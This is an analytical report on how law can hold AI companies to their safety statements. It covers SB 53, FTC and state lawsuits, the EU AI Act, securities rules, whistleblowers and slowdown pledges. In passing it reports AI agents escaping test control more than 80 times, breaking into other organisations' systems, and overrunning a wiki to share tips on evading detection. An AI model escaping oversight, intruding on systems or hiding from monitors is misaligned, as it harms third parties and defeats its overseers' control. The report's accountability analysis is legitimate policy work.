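The public may learn little from the incident reports that SB 53 requires. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and from January 2027 the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries. The law is therefore better at making companies publish their plans than at letting outsiders check what happened.

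### Misleading consumers

American consumer law is older and broader. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove the company meant to deceive.

The FTC has used its power over deceptive statements to make companies keep voluntary promises about privacy. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking several such promises, and Facebook settled by accepting a formal order. Facebook later paid $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order. The FTC could do the same to an AI company that breaks a promise about how it tests or monitors its models. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but once an order is in place, each violation can bring a fine of more than $50,000.

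The FTC has applied these rules to a claim about what AI can do. DoNotPay sold what it called a robot lawyer, and the FTC said the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The case concerned a product already on sale, so the FTC did not have to decide whether AI would one day replace lawyers.

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays Axios's account that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. The marketing materials would let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what they were doing. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that twelve days later, on the day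 Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

California went further on 16 November, when Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The complaint calls these assurances misleading and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

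OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that the company takes the matter seriously and has worked constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). According to the complaint, however, OpenAI produced mostly public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

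The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance, but not SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. Their exact wording will matter, but his introduction summarises OpenAI's assurances without quoting any. Even after 80 incidents, "We take safety seriously" is much harder to disprove than a specific claim about OpenAI's practices, such as "We test our models in secure environments".

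OpenAI might argue that its descriptions of its safety work were part of a public debate and are therefore protected as free speech. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from Nike in 2002. Nike had answered critics of its overseas factories in press releases and letters, and the court decided that these could count as commercial speech, which the state can regulate if it is misleading. Nike settled before any trial on whether the statements were false, but the ruling makes it harder for a company to treat factual claims about its own conduct as opinion.

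The maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, far lower than under SB 53, but a court can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation, which implies more than 240,000 violations. OpenAI could therefore owe far more if it repeated a misleading sentence to many customers than it would for 12 missing risk tiers.

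To win the nuisance claim, Bonta must show that OpenAI unreasonably interfered with a right the whole public shares. He could win even if OpenAI had never said anything about safety, but a company's statements can be evidence. California cities and counties won a nuisance case against makers of lead paint partly because the companies had promoted it for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. If OpenAI warned for years about AI-powered cyberattacks, as the complaint says it did, those warnings may help show that it could have foreseen this attack.

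If courts treat a company's public warnings as evidence of what it knew, that could discourage companies from warning the public, because a company that says nothing leaves less evidence. A court can reduce this problem by also giving credit to companies that acted on their warnings.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June over harm to ChatGPT users. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists ten counts, including four of deceptive or unfair trade practices and one of fraudulent misrepresentation. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. Naming Altman personally may give other chief executives a reason to check what they say about their products. Florida still has to prove that particular statements were false and contributed to the harm, which will be difficult for a count in which the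 state blames ChatGPT for harms ranging from addiction to mass shootings.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whether or not they have promised anything. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, keep their models secure and report serious incidents.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million. The Commission can also fine a provider that gives it incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. A company that exaggerates its safeguards in a blog post may face no consequences in Europe, but it could be fined for repeating the claim in response to such a request.

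Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems.

The companies have a serious defence, because the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could say that the Hugging Face break-in was such a test. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, which supports the defence, but the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, from a model family OpenAI had begun previewing in June. The Commission could also argue that the duty to manage risks applies throughout a model's life. If the exemption covers the whole incident, the Act may not apply when a model is most dangerous, before its developer has finished adding safeguards.

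### When the listener is an investor

A company that misleads people can lose much more money under securities law than under SB 53. A false statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The US Supreme Court has told courts to weigh an uncertain event's probability against the size of its effect. A 2% chance of losing a $1 trillion business is an expected loss of $20 billion, so an AI company can't treat a danger as immaterial just because it is unlikely.

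Investors who sue over an ordinary public statement generally have to show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about the truth. They don't have to show this if the false statement was in the registration documents for a share offering.

Two legal rules protect much of what AI executives say about the future. One covers puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Altman's "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world" would almost certainly qualify. The other, a 1995 law, protects listed companies' forecasts from private lawsuits if the company gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors can't prove that it knew the forecast was false. The law doesn't cover forecasts made in initial public offerings, but courts often protect those too if they come with specific warnings.

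Cases about "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI, show the limits of the protection. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) $400,000 in total. Delphia had said that it fed clients' data into its investment algorithms when it did not. In January 2025 the SEC found, without imposing a fine, that Presto Automation had claimed its voice system removed the need for restaurant staff to take drive-through orders, though most orders still needed human help.

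A few months later, prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $42 million, partly by saying that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the prosecutors, workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand, and the automation rate was effectively zero.

In all of these cases, the disputed claim described what a product already did. Forecasts carry less legal risk. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by Tesla shareholders over Elon Musk's optimistic statements about self-driving cars, partly because many of the statements were predictions or too vague. Yet in late 2025 California's motor vehicle regulator, relying on a judge's findings, ruled that Tesla had misled buyers by using the name "Autopilot". A company that defeats a shareholder lawsuit can therefore still be found to have misled consumers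 about the same technology.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's share sale gave it a strong financial reason to be careful about what it said in the offering documents. Suppose a false statement in them was discovered and the share price fell from the $83 that buyers paid to $63. If the buyers still held all 980 million shares, they could claim up to $19.6 billion. Anthropic could reduce that sum by proving that something else had caused part of the fall. A specific statement about the company's current practices therefore deserves more trust in those documents than in an interview.

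Listing a danger in an offering document has little downside for a company and helps it in court if something goes wrong, so careful and careless companies will both do it. A warning there that AI could cause a catastrophe is therefore weaker evidence of the company's sincerity than the same warning in an advertisement.

A company can also get into legal trouble by presenting something that has already happened as a possibility. A federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent, Alphabet, on this ground in 2021. After discovering a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network, Alphabet had told investors that its warnings about risk hadn't materially changed. If OpenAI sells shares, it would be misleading to warn investors that its agents "may" escape control when Bonta says the company has admitted to more than 80 such incidents.

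The best-documented difference between what Anthropic told investors and what it told the public concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Three months before telling investors that it had crossed its threshold, Anthropic publicly reported only that the speedup was "less than a factor of two". The public report did not include the figure of 1.97 that METR worked out from the private version.

Federal fraud rules don't generally require a company to volunteer every important fact, but they forbid half-truths, which are statements that mislead because of what they leave out. If Anthropic had written "less than a factor of two" in its offering documents, investors could have argued that leaving out the estimate of 1.97 made the statement a half-truth. Anthropic could have replied that the estimate was uncertain and that a precise figure would have made it look more accurate than it was. For a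 safety report, nobody has to settle that argument unless someone shows that the report misled investors or broke SB 53's rule on statements about catastrophic risk.

When Amodei tells the public that Anthropic has given up revenue for its mission, he is offering a reason to trust the company, but shareholders have reason to expect lower profits as a result. Lemonade, an insurance company that went public in 2020 as a public benefit corporation, warned investors that its public purpose could hurt its financial performance. Such a warning makes it harder for investors to complain if the company gives up profit, but it doesn't oblige the company to do so.

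OpenAI may face closer scrutiny when it sells shares. The *OpenAI Report Card* says ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings before the sale. They are concerned about conflicts of interest, which the SEC can investigate more easily than promises to benefit humanity.

### Employees who know more than the public

Outsiders can rarely prove that a safety claim is false without help from inside the company. SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious public danger or a violation of the law to managers, Bonta's office or federal regulators. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents.

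That definition leaves out many people who might notice a problem. A safety specialist who reported the messages OpenAI's agents were exchanging in May would probably have qualified for protection under SB 53, but an engineer who came across them while repairing a server might not have.

Other laws fill part of the gap. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell a government agency about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. The SEC can pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a case that brings in more than $1 million, and its rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop staff from contacting it. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, its employees also have federal protection when they report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

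These laws mainly help people who can point to a likely violation. An employee who thinks a lawful but reckless experiment could hurt people has fewer options, unless SB 53 covers their job. None of the laws clearly protects someone who tells a journalist that the chief executive doesn't believe his own forecasts.

Companies have also used contracts to keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After journalists revealed this, Altman apologised and the company released former employees from the agreements. The silence of people who left before then is therefore poor evidence that they had no criticism of OpenAI or its earlier statements.

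From 2027, Bonta must publish an annual summary of the reports his office receives under SB 53, according to Fisher Phillips, another law firm. The summary may show whether employees are using the law. A small number of reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that companies are behaving well, that few employees qualify, or that those who do are afraid to report.

### What the law can reach

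The kind of statement that carries the most legal risk is a specific claim about what a company is doing now, which isn't among the five kinds described at the start of this report. Companies often put such claims next to values and forecasts, as in "We care about safety and monitor every agent."

| Kind of statement | Example | What the law can do |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about present practice | "We monitor every test of our agents." | Consumer, securities and AI laws can all punish it if it is false |
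| Legal duty | A court order to monitor agents | A court can enforce it directly |
| Voluntary commitment | "We will give every model a risk tier." | California can enforce it as part of a required framework; elsewhere, regulators usually have to show deception |
| Forecast | "Superintelligence will arrive by 2028." | Very little, unless the speaker doesn't believe it or hides facts that undermine it |
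| Policy proposal | "Congress should tax AI profits." | Almost nothing, because the US Constitution protects people who petition the government |
| Statement of values | "We want everyone to share in the gains." | Almost nothing, unless it contains a factual claim |

The examples are invented. The first row shows why a company might prefer to say "we are committed to monitoring" instead of "we monitor every test". The two sound alike, but the first gives a regulator much less to disprove, so a reader should ask for the second.

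The law puts some limits on forecasts. The Supreme Court decided in 2015 that an opinion in a share-offering document can mislead investors if the speaker doesn't hold it, or if it leaves out important facts about its basis. Suppose OpenAI wrote in such a document that it expected superintelligence by 2028, while its internal estimates all pointed to 2040. The forecast would imply something false about what the company knew at the time. Investors could sue without waiting until 2028, but they would need the internal estimates as evidence.

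A lawsuit can force a company to hand over that kind of evidence, as Musk's case against OpenAI did, even though it failed. Bonta's suit could reveal more about the 80 incidents than OpenAI has published, if the court orders the company to produce its records and doesn't seal them.

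## How can a reader test a new statement, such as a call to slow AI down?

A reader can judge a new statement by asking six questions. What exactly does the speaker promise? When is it due? What would the speaker have to give up to keep the promise? Who could see a breach? Who could punish it? How has the speaker acted on similar promises?

AI companies' 2026 calls for a slowdown or binding controls do poorly on most of these questions, because the companies mainly asked governments and competitors to act. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one does better, although the wait would probably delay the company's progress by only a few days per model.

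### Five statements and their scores

In June 2026 Anthropic released a legislative proposal alongside an essay by Amodei. He wanted qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

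Calls to slow AI down grew in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. On 14 September, Altman replied on X that he would welcome "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements for frontier AI". He had already backed "pacing" in July, when workers at leading AI companies asked for a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*.

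The table scores these two statements and three others: OpenAI's letter asking Governor Newsom to strengthen SB 53, Alexandr Wang's November post on human control, and Anthropic's 14-day wait. A 2 means a reader gets a clear and reassuring answer, a 1 means a partial one, and a 0 means little or no answer.

| Statement | Exact promise | Deadline | Cost | Visible breach | Punishment | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
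| Altman's post | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI's letter to Newsom | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Amodei's June proposal | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wang's post | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The scores are rough judgements, and adding them up would be a mistake because an exact deadline doesn't make up for a trivial cost.

### Altman's post

Altman said that OpenAI itself now writes "explicit safety cases" before training runs that it expects to "significantly increase capability", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. This claim gets a 2 because it describes present practice, so OpenAI could face penalties under consumer law if it were false. But OpenAI decides which training runs count, and outsiders can't tell whether it wrote a safety case unless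 it publishes the case or lets an auditor see it.

The slowdown treaty is much vaguer, and news reports disagree about what Altman asked for. Forlini wrote that Altman wanted government support in coordinating an international slowdown treaty with China. According to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *奥特曼：控制AI开发不等于停止 美国竞争压力再大也不能鲁莽行事* (2026), he asked only for Washington's help with international coordination. Neither account mentions a date, a speed or a way to check that anyone had slowed down. A week later, OpenAI called for a US-led coalition on AI safety, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026). Such a coalition can exist for years without slowing AI development.

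Altman admitted that putting safety first would have a cost, and investors seem to have expected one. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main investors, fell 13% that Monday. But Musk and Amodei had also just called for a slowdown, so the fall can't be attributed to Altman alone. Earlier that month, Altman had told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow its frontier work, and confirmed that it would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He did not name a training run that OpenAI would delay.

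OpenAI's record scores a 1 because the company opposed or softened most safety bills until 2026 and then backed several. Its record on disclosure matters more when only OpenAI can see whether it is keeping a promise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier takeover of a German programming wiki by its agents. The agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the wiki to share tips on avoiding detection.

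Altman wrote in the post that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, to begin this work. That should make the company easier to hold to account, because critics can quote him if OpenAI later blames Congress for a lack of progress.

### The letter, the June proposal and the "handover"

The shutdown controls and audits that OpenAI requested in its letter are specific enough for a legislator to write into a bill, but the audits would add little to its costs, since it had already endorsed them in Illinois. The letter gets a 2 for visibility because California's legislative committees list the organisations that register support for or opposition to a bill, so everyone will be able to see if OpenAI fights a bill containing its own requests. The letter has no deadline, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027,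 so OpenAI will have to make the case again to his successor.

Amodei's June proposal is more specific, naming the dangers, the kind of tester and the power he wants the government to have. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. They have a point about cost, since Anthropic has large safety teams. But the company with the most capable model is also likely to be the first to have a release blocked. A firm that only wanted to burden its rivals could have asked for rules that were less risky for itself, such as expensive paperwork requirements.

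Anthropic gets a 2 for its record on legislation because its lobbying has mostly matched its public position. In November Amodei added that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Companies that want a weak federal law usually ask for it to limit state laws and protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the essay, strongly agreed with Amodei on both points.

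Wang may well be sincere in the warning against a "handover" to AI that Mills quoted, but he doesn't say in it which decisions count as a handover or what Meta would refuse to build. Meta could automate almost anything without contradicting the warning. The company scores 1 for its record because it published a safety framework and later improved it, but also opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the EU's code of practice.

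### Has any company slowed down?

Anthropic has slowed down slightly by putting off pre-training its next model from November to January. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes what Anthropic risks losing to OpenAI, but it overstates how much time society gains, because OpenAI keeps working in the meantime.

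The 14-day wait applies to each new model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". The mathematician Olle Häggström calculated in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that if people lose control of AI after six more generations of Claude, the waits would delay that loss by 84 days.

Häggström deliberately made the generous assumption that all progress stops during the wait. In practice, Anthropic's researchers would keep working with the previous model. If the new model made their work 25% faster, they would do in 14 days without it what would take 11.2 days with it, so the wait would set them back about three days. Over six generations, the delay would be 17 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay them by 12 to 18 days per model.

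An advantage of the design is that the wait slows research most when models improve explosively, which is when Amodei says society needs it. By the same arithmetic, if a new model made research ten times faster, a 14-day wait would delay research by 12.6 days instead of three. Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait over time.

The wait also scores well because outsiders can check it. Since September, Anthropic has promised independent evaluators the same kind of permanent access as its own risk-assessment staff, and they can publish their findings without its editorial control. Amodei wrote in November that the first evaluators had started work. Their role includes verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments, so they should be able to see whether it uses a new model for research during the wait. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and could end it openly without breaking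 its word. It also decides which models advance the frontier. Anthropic earlier withdrew its promise to pause, which is a good reason not to score its record higher than 1.

OpenAI's pace is harder to judge. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but cancelling a release doesn't slow the training of the next model, and a safety case slows training only if someone is prepared to decide that it has failed. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's essay, but the available evidence doesn't show any change of pace at his companies or at Meta.

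### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

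The available evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta supports any of the three bills. A reader can still compare the bills with what the companies have asked for, to see which bills the companies should find easy to endorse.

Anthropic should find it easier than other companies to support the SAFE AI Act, the bill that comes closest to the five principles for legislation Amodei named in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. They might disagree on liability, because the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties, while Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care. Anthropic could reasonably ask for a change to that provision and still support the bill. The bills that Mowshowitz picks out as Amodei's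 specific requests (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) aim to keep advanced chips out of China, which would slow Anthropic's foreign competitors but not Anthropic.

In June, OpenAI asked for a "comprehensive federal framework" in which CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would evaluate the most capable models (quoted in Invezz, *Recursive self-improvement*, 2026). All three bills propose something similar, but OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks, and none of the bills fully does that. If OpenAI rejects all three for this reason, a single national rulebook matters more to it than quick federal regulation.

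The bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If their sponsors reintroduce them, companies will have a chance to take a position before the first hearings.

### "We will slow down if everyone else does"

Anthropic insisted in June that "multiple well-resourced labs" would have to pause together (Fortune, 2026), which is a coherent position. People can vote for higher taxes without donating to the government, because their own donation would change almost nothing and the tax would change a lot. Similarly, a company may sincerely think that a joint slowdown would make the world safer but that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone less careful.

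Häggström rejects this reasoning. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. The principle is hard to argue with, but it applies only if stopping alone would delay the disaster, which Anthropic disputes.

The more damaging objection is that a conditional offer costs little when agreement is unlikely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a slowdown would cost a company $10 billion and that proposing one earns it $200 million worth of goodwill. If the chance of agreement is 1%, the expected cost of the offer is $100 million, so even a company opposed to a slowdown would gain by proposing one. At a 10% chance, the expected cost is $1 billion, and the same company would do better to say nothing. A conditional offer is therefore better evidence of sincerity when agreement is more likely.

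In September, agreement looked unlikely. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reported that Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that Vice President JD Vance said the companies' pleas for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

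The odds have since improved a little. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents and cites a White House accord that recommends steps similar to embedding evaluators. A slowdown agreement would need inspectors and a hotline, though neither is itself a slowdown.

Antitrust law gives the companies a partial excuse for not coordinating. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI, and they based the complaint on the companies' own public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). A company that talks about a slowdown can therefore face legal costs even if nobody slows down. But the lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests.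 A company can also adopt a waiting period without any agreement, publish it and hope that others copy it.

Karpf raises a different doubt, that Anthropic is winning the race and so has an obvious reason to suggest that everyone slow down. Amodei's September essay supports this reading, perhaps more than he intended, because he wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If that is true, Anthropic would lose little commercially even if every government accepted his proposal. The proposal could still be good, but we can learn little from it about how much Anthropic would sacrifice.

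Amodei worried in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. If he believes that forecast, he can't leave the next year's safety to Congress, so what Anthropic does alone in 2027 will test his beliefs better than what he asks others to do.

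A company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown should be working to bring it about. It can let inspectors in before anyone else does, as Anthropic has, because rivals will not slow down unless they can check on one another. It can also say exactly what would trigger its promise to pause. Anthropic's promise refers to "multiple" laboratories, which leaves open whether one absent competitor would call off the pause. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the June call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*), and publishing a list of conditions would be a good way to answer him.

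### What to watch in 2027

| Statement | Would raise confidence | Would lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's post | OpenAI publishes a safety case, or an outside auditor confirms that it delayed a training run because a case failed | Court records or staff reveal a major training run that began without a safety case |
| OpenAI's letter to Newsom | OpenAI registers support for a California bill with audits and shutdown controls | OpenAI backs a federal law that overrides SB 53 and requires no audits |
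| Amodei's June proposal | Anthropic endorses, by name, a bill that would let the government block its own next model | Anthropic asks Congress to remove or narrow that power |
| Wang's post | Meta publishes a list of decisions that it will not let AI make without human approval | A group funded by Meta campaigns against candidates who want such limits |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The evaluators confirm that Anthropic kept to it, and the company lengthens it | Anthropic trains a much better model and decides that it doesn't advance the frontier |

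The first test will come in January, when Anthropic's postponed training run is due to begin. Starting on time would prove little either way, since six weeks may have been enough to finish the work. A second delay would be stronger evidence of sincerity than the first, particularly if OpenAI had released a better model in the meantime. Anthropic could make either outcome more informative by publishing beforehand what its security and alignment teams must achieve before the run can start.
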